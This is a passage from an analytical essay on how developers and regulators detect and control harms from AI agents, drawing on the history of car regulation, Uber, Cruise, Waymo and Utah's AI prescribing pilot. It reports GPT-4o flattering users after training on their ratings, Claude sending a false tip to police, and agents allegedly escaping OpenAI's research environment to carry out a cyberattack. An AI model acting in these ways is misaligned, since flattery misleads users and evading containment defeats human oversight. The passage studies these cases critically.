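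Car makers would also have been wrong to follow every complaint. In 2015, 37 per cent of owners said they did not want Apple CarPlay in their next car, and 38 per cent did not want Android Auto. Both systems connect a phone to the car's screen. By 2026, trouble connecting to them had been the industry's most common problem for three years in a row. Such frequent complaints suggest that many drivers were trying to use the systems, so demand had evidently formed. Von Hippel would expect this, since most owners in 2015 had little experience of either system.

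### What usage data leaves out

Agent developers usually rely on usage records and ratings, which are cheaper than surveys. Both can be skewed by a selection effect, in which people who give feedback differ from those who do not. Tesla's early customers, for example, were enthusiasts who often overlooked faults, according to J.D. Power's 2024 release. As Tesla sold to a wider public, satisfaction with some of its more troublesome features fell. A company that relied only on feedback from its first customers would have been too confident that later ones would be satisfied.

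Suppose an update gives an agent to 1 million people, of whom 100,000 try it and the rest ignore it. A month later, 40,000 still use it, and 90 per cent of them rate it highly. The developer can truthfully announce that nine out of ten users like the agent, although those 36,000 people are only 3.6 per cent of everyone who received it. The 60,000 who tried it and stopped probably know the most about its faults, but the ratings don't include them.

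Records of use also include accidental use. If a developer puts the agent's button where the search box used to be, people will click on it out of habit. The developer can discard sessions that end within a few seconds, but this doesn't work for an agent that starts by itself and summarises every email. Measuring how often people keep the agent's output would be better, though they may keep a bad summary because they never read it.

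People who ignore a feature may not need it, may not trust it or may not know it exists. In the 2021 survey, 61 per cent of owners had never used their car's built-in shop, but only about half of them said they had no need for it. The 2025 survey asked about a "car wash mode" that closes the windows and turns off the wipers. Car makers often put it deep in a menu, and 38 per cent of owners said they needed better instructions. A manufacturer that looked only at how often drivers used the mode might drop a feature they would have liked if they could have found it.

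Explanations can change people's opinions too. Owners who learned about trailer assistance from a dealer rated it 8.69 out of 10, compared with 7.83 for those who learned about it elsewhere. Some of the difference may be another selection effect, because people who often tow trailers are more likely to ask for a demonstration. An agent delivered by update usually comes without a demonstration.

A developer can avoid much of this uncertainty by surveying a random sample of everyone who has the agent, whether or not they have opened it. It should also survey people who stopped using the agent. These surveys would still miss bystanders, who don't appear on customer lists.

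### When approval made ChatGPT worse

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows that ratings can mislead a developer even when people chose the product and use it often. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a set of reward signals scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. A thumbs down often identifies a real mistake, but people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to agree too much. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had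 limited this tendency.

The expert testers whose doubts OpenAI overruled had been more concerned about the model's tone and had not specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. The company therefore had only the testers' vague unease to weigh against good results from its automated tests and user trial. It later called releasing the update "the wrong call".

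The trial users could judge whether they liked an answer, but they could not easily judge how months of agreement from the model would affect them. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A larger trial of the same kind would have measured users' immediate reactions more precisely, but not the long-term effects.

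OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early use and feedback had shown that something was wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Supporters of early release can fairly point out that two days of public use revealed a problem that months of internal discussion had not prevented. OpenAI also learned that many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier.

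OpenAI promised that concerns about behaviour could block a launch, and it began adding tests for sycophancy. It also said it would give more weight to testers' judgement, announce even small updates and explain their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

OpenAI also planned to let volunteers try some updates in an "alpha" phase before launch. Volunteers have agreed to take part, and OpenAI can ask them detailed questions. But they are probably keener on ChatGPT than most users, so OpenAI would still need to find out how an update affects people who wouldn't volunteer, including those who rely on ChatGPT when they are distressed.

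### Features withdrawn within days

Developers withdrew several unpopular AI features quickly in 2026, which supporters could cite as evidence that feedback works. On 7 July, Meta launched an image generator that could use photos from public Instagram accounts unless their owners opted out. According to The Straits Times' *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026), the actor Hannah Einbinder urged people to turn the setting off, and on 9 July the actors' union SAG-AFTRA did the same. Meta removed the feature the next day, saying it had "missed the mark".

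Three weeks later, Google added a tool to Google Earth that let people create fake satellite images. *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that Google announced the tool's removal a day after unveiling it. The report includes an AI-generated picture of fires on an Iranian island with an important oil terminal. Google said that professionals had found useful purposes for the tool. *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (Axios, 2026) reports that Google also said the images carried watermarks and did not appear to others in the main version of Google Earth.

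Both companies responded within days, much faster than a car maker could remove a screen. *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) is more critical, describing two years in which technology companies put AI into every product as fast as they could. A company that keeps having to withdraw features may be responding well to each complaint without learning to consult people beforehand. Meta, for example, could have asked SAG-AFTRA about the default setting before the launch.

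The critics in these cases were also unusually well placed to complain. Those who objected to Google's tool included journalists and experts in satellite images, who could make a convincing fake and publish it. Meta's critics included a famous actor and a national union whose members faced a threat that was easy to understand. Neither company needed usage data to discover the problem, and the data might have looked encouraging, since people who enjoy making fake images would use such tools heavily.

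Many harms that agents cause are harder to see. A job applicant, for example, won't know that an agent misread his CV. Anthropic took two months to detect and report a false tip that Claude had sent to the Philadelphia police, while OpenAI took two days to notice that a chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people was flattering them. Quick withdrawals are therefore good evidence that companies respond to visible, embarrassing harms, but they provide very little evidence about harms that nobody has noticed.

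A developer has to look for those harms, for example by choosing sessions at random, checking everything the agent did and, where possible, asking the people who received its messages what happened next. If reviewers examined 3,000 sessions thoroughly and found no failures, the rule of three would give an upper bound of one in 1,000 on the failure rate. If users report only one failure in 100, it would take 300,000 uses without a complaint to give the same bound. Careful checking can therefore replace much public exposure, although it still won't reveal the rarest faults.

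Such a review also requires reading people's private sessions, and someone who never asked for the agent is unlikely to have agreed to that. A developer could instead pay a varied group of people, including some with little interest in AI, to use the agent and let reviewers see the results.

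## What leverage regulators keep

Regulators can make a developer look for faults it would rather not find, or take its product off the market. How much they achieve depends on when they act. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why the timing is difficult in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. At first, people can easily change a technology but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

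*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) describes Collingridge's own example, the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. Everyone now knows about the pollution, but so many other things depend on cars that changing cars means changing many of those things too. People also come to depend on a technology, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that groups with an interest in keeping it form around it and obstruct later attempts to control it.

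Collingridge thought early prediction was hopeless, so he advised choosing technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply, a property he called corrigibility. Croy objects that the monitoring this requires costs money, and a developer can't decide how much to spend without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. He also thinks people are seldom completely ignorant of a technology's effects. In 1990, for instance, people could forecast the effects of electric cars far better than people in 1908 could forecast those of petrol cars. The effects of agents are probably also partly predictable. Anyone could have predicted that an agent with access to email would sometimes write to the wrong person, but it is much harder to predict how an office will work after its staff have relied on agents for ten years.

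### How Uber became hard to ban

Some companies try to reach the later stage, when control is difficult, as fast as they can. In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, Pollman and Barry (2017) use the title term for building a business that depends largely on getting the law changed. Such companies start operating in a legal grey area or break the law, grow "too big to ban" before regulators respond, and then mobilise their users politically.

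Uber is their main example. Most large US cities regulated taxis heavily, and many limited the number of licences. Barry and Pollman (2016), in a draft of the same article, describe how Uber started anyway and reportedly ignored an order to stop in San Francisco, its first city. Uber sometimes cut fares so far that it was in effect paying people to ride. This lost money but created a large group of people who would complain if a politician took the service away.

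When Virginia's motor vehicle department ordered Uber to stop, the company sent its users the contact details of the official involved. Hundreds wrote to him within days. Uber also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary had told the department to leave Uber's drivers alone. In New York in 2015, Uber added a button to its app that supposedly showed the effect of Mayor Bill de Blasio's plan to limit its growth. The predicted wait was always 25 minutes, and the button linked to a petition. City hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days and dropped the plan.

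The tactic does not always work, and its effects can wear off. New York limited the number of ride-hailing cars in 2018, after Uber had grown much larger. The public can also benefit from the tactic. Pollman and Barry note that such companies may overturn rules that protect a small group at everyone else's expense, as some occupational licences do. But a company will use its political power for its own interests, whether or not the public shares them.

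### Whether weak demand leaves regulators more time

Uber's method of rallying users against regulation depends on people who would miss the service. Agents made by other companies booked four Uber rides in Halloween week 2026. If a city had banned such bookings the next day, few people would have emailed its mayor to object. In this respect, releasing a product ahead of demand eases Collingridge's dilemma, because evidence about its harms begins to accumulate while few people depend on it.

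A product that few people use produces little evidence about how often it fails. Even if agents made 500 deliveries without a mistake, they might still fail as often as once in every 170. Regulators with small staffs also tend to investigate products that people complain about, and an agent that few people use generates few complaints. Regulators may therefore not use the extra time that weak demand gives them.

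Defaults and bundling can shorten that time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an update gives 200 million people an agent and only 1 per cent come to rely on it. That is still 2 million people, a hundred times the number of emails that reached New York's city hall. The other 198 million won't offset them, because people seldom campaign against a feature they ignore. The agent can also become hard to remove even if nobody is fond of it, because employers may stop training staff to do the work by hand and other software companies may build products that need it.

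But when an agent is on by default, a regulator also has a mild remedy. It can order the developer to leave the agent off until the user turns it on. Anyone who wants the agent could still use it, so few users would protest, and the developer would find it hard to rally them against the regulator as Uber did. The regulator still has to act early. Australia's consumer regulator sued Microsoft over the Copilot bundle a year after the company introduced it, and by then many subscribers had already paid the higher price.

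### Self-certification and the Cybercab

How early a regulator can act depends partly on the law, as US car regulation shows. Under federal law, carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA checks afterwards. In California, a company needs the state's permission before it can run cars without a driver.

Tesla's Cybercab has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service with a small number of them in Austin, Texas, after telling NHTSA that it had certified them. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) shows that the agency opened an audit the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. The agency wants to examine the process and technical data behind the certification, including how far Tesla relied on its own decision that some standards did not apply to the Cybercab.

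Makers of new kinds of product often face the question of whether existing rules apply to them. Many car safety standards assume a human driver. If a standard describes how a brake pedal must work, a company can argue that it doesn't apply to a car without one. That argument may be sound for some standards, but under self-certification the company decides first, and passengers are already riding when the regulator checks. Uber similarly argued that taxi laws did not cover a phone app.

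NHTSA opened the audit almost immediately after the launch, so a regulator can be attentive even when companies certify their own cars. But an audit does not take cars off the road. The agency also depends on outsiders to report faults. On 23 September it received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis broke the speed limit in school zones, with three links to video footage. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records that the agency began considering whether to grant the petition on 9 October. The record lists no crashes. If the allegation is correct, a member of the public noticed a serious fault that nobody was required to test for in advance.

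### Permits: Cruise and Waymo

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing driverless cars and for offering them commercially. When the DMV granted commercial permits to Cruise and Waymo in September 2021, it said a company also needed authorisation from a second state agency to run a commercial passenger service (California DMV, 2021).

On 2 October 2023, another vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked to a stop, then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath, travelling about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. Cruise representatives met with the California DMV the next day. According to the suspension order from California DMV (2023), the video they showed ended at the first stop, and they did not mention that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from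 another government agency and received the full video on 13 October.

Eleven days later, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service, effective immediately. The agency's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists several grounds, including that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. It had 60 days to request a hearing, but a request would not lift the suspension. To get the permits back, Cruise had to satisfy the DMV that it had corrected the problem. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

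The DMV acted even faster against Waymo, and more narrowly. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on a freeway near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. On 11 November, the DMV called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from every freeway in the state, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The cars could still run on ordinary streets. Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It also chose to suspend freeway trips in its other markets.

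The DMV took six days to restrict Waymo, while Tesla's recall came more than two years after NHTSA began investigating Autopilot. Part of the difference is due to scale, since NHTSA was dealing with about 2 million privately owned cars and the DMV with one company's fleet. But the permit also matters, because it lets California keep cars off the road until the company shows that it has corrected the fault, whereas under the federal system they normally stay on the road until the regulator has built a case.

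Both companies held valid permits at the time of these incidents, so the permits did not prevent any of them. Prior approval also depends on honest information. The 737 MAX required approval from the Federal Aviation Administration, which gave it without knowing how powerful the flight-control software had become. The two companies' permits were useful mainly because the state could withdraw them quickly.

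A company can sometimes avoid stricter regulation by how it describes its product. California's driverless permits don't apply to a Tesla whose owner is supposed to supervise it, even if the owner is looking at a phone. Similarly, if a law treated agents with human approval more leniently, developers would have a reason to add an "Approve" button but little reason to check whether anyone read the request before clicking it.

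### The seat-belt interlock

A regulator with strong legal powers can still lose them if the public turns against it. In the early 1970s few Americans wore seat belts. For the 1974 model year, US safety rules let carmakers choose between automatic protection, such as airbags, and an interlock that stopped the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. Nearly all carmakers chose the interlock.

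Many more people wore seat belts in cars that had the interlock, but drivers hated it. A bag of shopping or a dog on the passenger seat could stop the car from starting, and many owners disconnected the device. In October 1974 Congress barred NHTSA from requiring interlocks and limited compulsory belt buzzers to eight seconds. It also gave itself a veto over any future rule requiring airbags. This left NHTSA with less power over seat belts and airbags than it had before the interlock. Congress kept the buzzer limit until 2012.

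Here the government was pushing a product that few people had asked for. It inconvenienced drivers on every trip, but most would never have a crash in which it saved their lives. A rule requiring agents to ask permission before every action would have the same weakness, and the harm it prevented would often have been to someone other than the user. A rule limited to expensive or irreversible actions would be more likely to stay in force.

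### Ratings instead of bans

Euro NCAP's safety ratings influence carmakers without banning anything. Since January 2026 the programme has awarded points for physical controls on nine functions, including the indicators, horn and wipers. The Next Web's *JD Power says 35% of passenger screens have never been used* (2026) reports that these controls are worth five of the 30 points for driver engagement. A carmaker can still put everything on a touchscreen and accept a lower score, though a touchscreen that meets the requirements can also earn points.

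Ratings of this kind depend on competition for buyers, many of whom look for the stars that carmakers advertise. Euro NCAP also avoids the problem that NHTSA had with the interlock, because drivers dislike hunting through menus and have no reason to oppose ratings that favor buttons. The European Union uses law for requirements that drivers might resist. Since July 2026, every new car registered there has needed a system that warns a distracted driver.

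A rating for agents would help companies choose between them, and Gray Swan's tracker of cheating rates is a step toward one. A rating would do much less for someone who receives an agent in an update, because she isn't choosing. Regulators could make ratings matter for bundled agents by requiring a minimum score before a developer may turn an agent on by default. Developers could still sell lower-scoring agents to people who want them.

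### What the law requires of agents

Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, found only one formal government framework written specifically for agents, which Singapore published on 22 January 2026. Neither the European Union nor the United States had one.

The EU's AI Act still applies to agents, but the obligations depend on the model inside the agent and on how the agent is used. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) explains that developers of general-purpose models have had direct duties since 2 August 2025, including documenting their models and passing information to companies that build on them. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Stricter rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, were due in August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them to December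 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, the maker will assess its own system, much as US carmakers do. An agent that only books meetings would normally fall outside the high-risk rules.

Singapore's framework is voluntary. It describes agents as systems that plan and act over several steps to reach a user's goal, and says there is no agreed exact definition. It advises organisations to limit what an agent can access, decide in advance which actions need a person's approval, and test the agent before using it. Organisations that deploy agents remain accountable for them.

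Wang compares these approaches by asking who should have the final say over an agent's actions. He accepts that the developer should control a model's most dangerous capabilities, but argues that the organisation using an agent should decide whether the agent may, for example, change a supplier's contract, because the organisation knows the circumstances and will bear the consequences. Wang works for a company and is promoting his own system for managing such decisions, but his argument is sensible for a bank or a hospital.

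Wang's argument fits bundled agents less well, because it assumes that somebody decided to deploy the agent. When a developer adds an agent to a clinic's email program overnight, the clinic may be accountable for it before anyone there knows it exists. A regulator could address this by treating the developer as the deployer until the customer turns the agent on. Wang's argument also leaves out bystanders, who bear some of the consequences and have no say.

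### Who can stop a release

In the EU, developers can release a general-purpose model without an authority's approval. Since August 2026, however, the European Commission has been able to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine a developer that refuses. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

No US federal statute gives an agency general power to block the release of an AI agent. The main federal guidance, the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is voluntary. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require them to get approval before a release.

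Some developers have asked for more regulation. Wang reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in June 2026 for testing frontier models and for blocking or reversing their release if they did not meet safety standards. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress was narrower, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An agent that sent private files to the wrong people would fall far short of that threshold. The bill would also override some state laws, although Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

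American authorities can also sue after the harm has happened. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over a July cyberattack, allegedly by agents that had escaped from its internal research environment. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the attorney general also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If they are accurate, a power to block releases would not have helped, because OpenAI was still experimenting with the models.

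Regulators have the most control where an activity already needs a licence. Prescribing medicine without one is illegal, so a company that wants an AI to prescribe has to ask the state first, whereas it can release an agent that sends emails without anyone's permission.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah agreed to such a request in 2026. The pilot began on 5 October, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). It allows Nolla Health's AI system to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications.

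Oversight loosens in stages. A doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, then review each decision afterwards for the next 400. After that, a doctor checks a weekly sample. If the doctors find no mistakes in the first 100 cases, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 per cent on the error rate. If they find none in the first 500, the bound falls to 0.6 per cent.

Those bounds would be far too high for a drug that could kill, but they are more reasonable for acne creams. The short list of treatments therefore matters as much as the number of patients. The final stage is the weakest. Suppose the doctors check 20 prescriptions a week (an invented number) and, after an update, the AI starts making a mistake with one patient in 100. They would have only about an 18 per cent chance of seeing a mistake in any one week, and a slightly better than even chance within four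 weeks. After a large update, the pilot should probably return to an earlier stage.

The pilot also fits Collingridge's advice well. Utah can learn from real patients while few people depend on the system, and it could easily tighten the oversight again. A state could treat agents that spend money similarly, starting with low spending limits and checking every purchase, but it would first need a law that required developers to ask for permission.

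### Whether remote updates solve the problem

Developers can reply that Collingridge was worried about physical technologies, whereas they can correct an agent on every computer within days. OpenAI took only days to withdraw a GPT-4o update that flattered users, which supports their argument. If they are right, regulators lose little by waiting.

The car recalls support this much less. Tesla also recalled Autopilot through a software update, but the update came years after the first warnings, and NHTSA soon began investigating whether it had worked.

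On 18 May 2026, Waymo's cars drove into active construction zones on freeways. Waymo was well placed to fix the problem because it knew exactly what had gone wrong, operates its own fleet and can update every car remotely. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that restrictions and corrective actions followed, and in June TechCrunch reported that Waymo was recalling nearly 4,000 robotaxis to prevent it from happening again. Less than five months later, three of them drove into the closure near Burlingame.

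Remote updates speed up only the delivery of a repair. Corrigibility, in Collingridge's sense, also requires someone to notice the fault and engineers to find a repair that works. Finding a working repair was evidently the hard part for Waymo.

Software does make it easy to stop a service. Waymo took its cars off freeways in every market within days, although it did not yet know how to make them safe there. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, notes that this was its second halt to freeway trips in California that year. The halts were tolerable because passengers could still travel by slower roads. Switching off an agent that thousands of offices use to pay their suppliers would be much more disruptive, and a regulator might hesitate to order it. Before a developer turns such an agent on for everyone, regulators could require it to show that it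 can disable a single ability, such as making payments, and that customers can still do the work without that ability.
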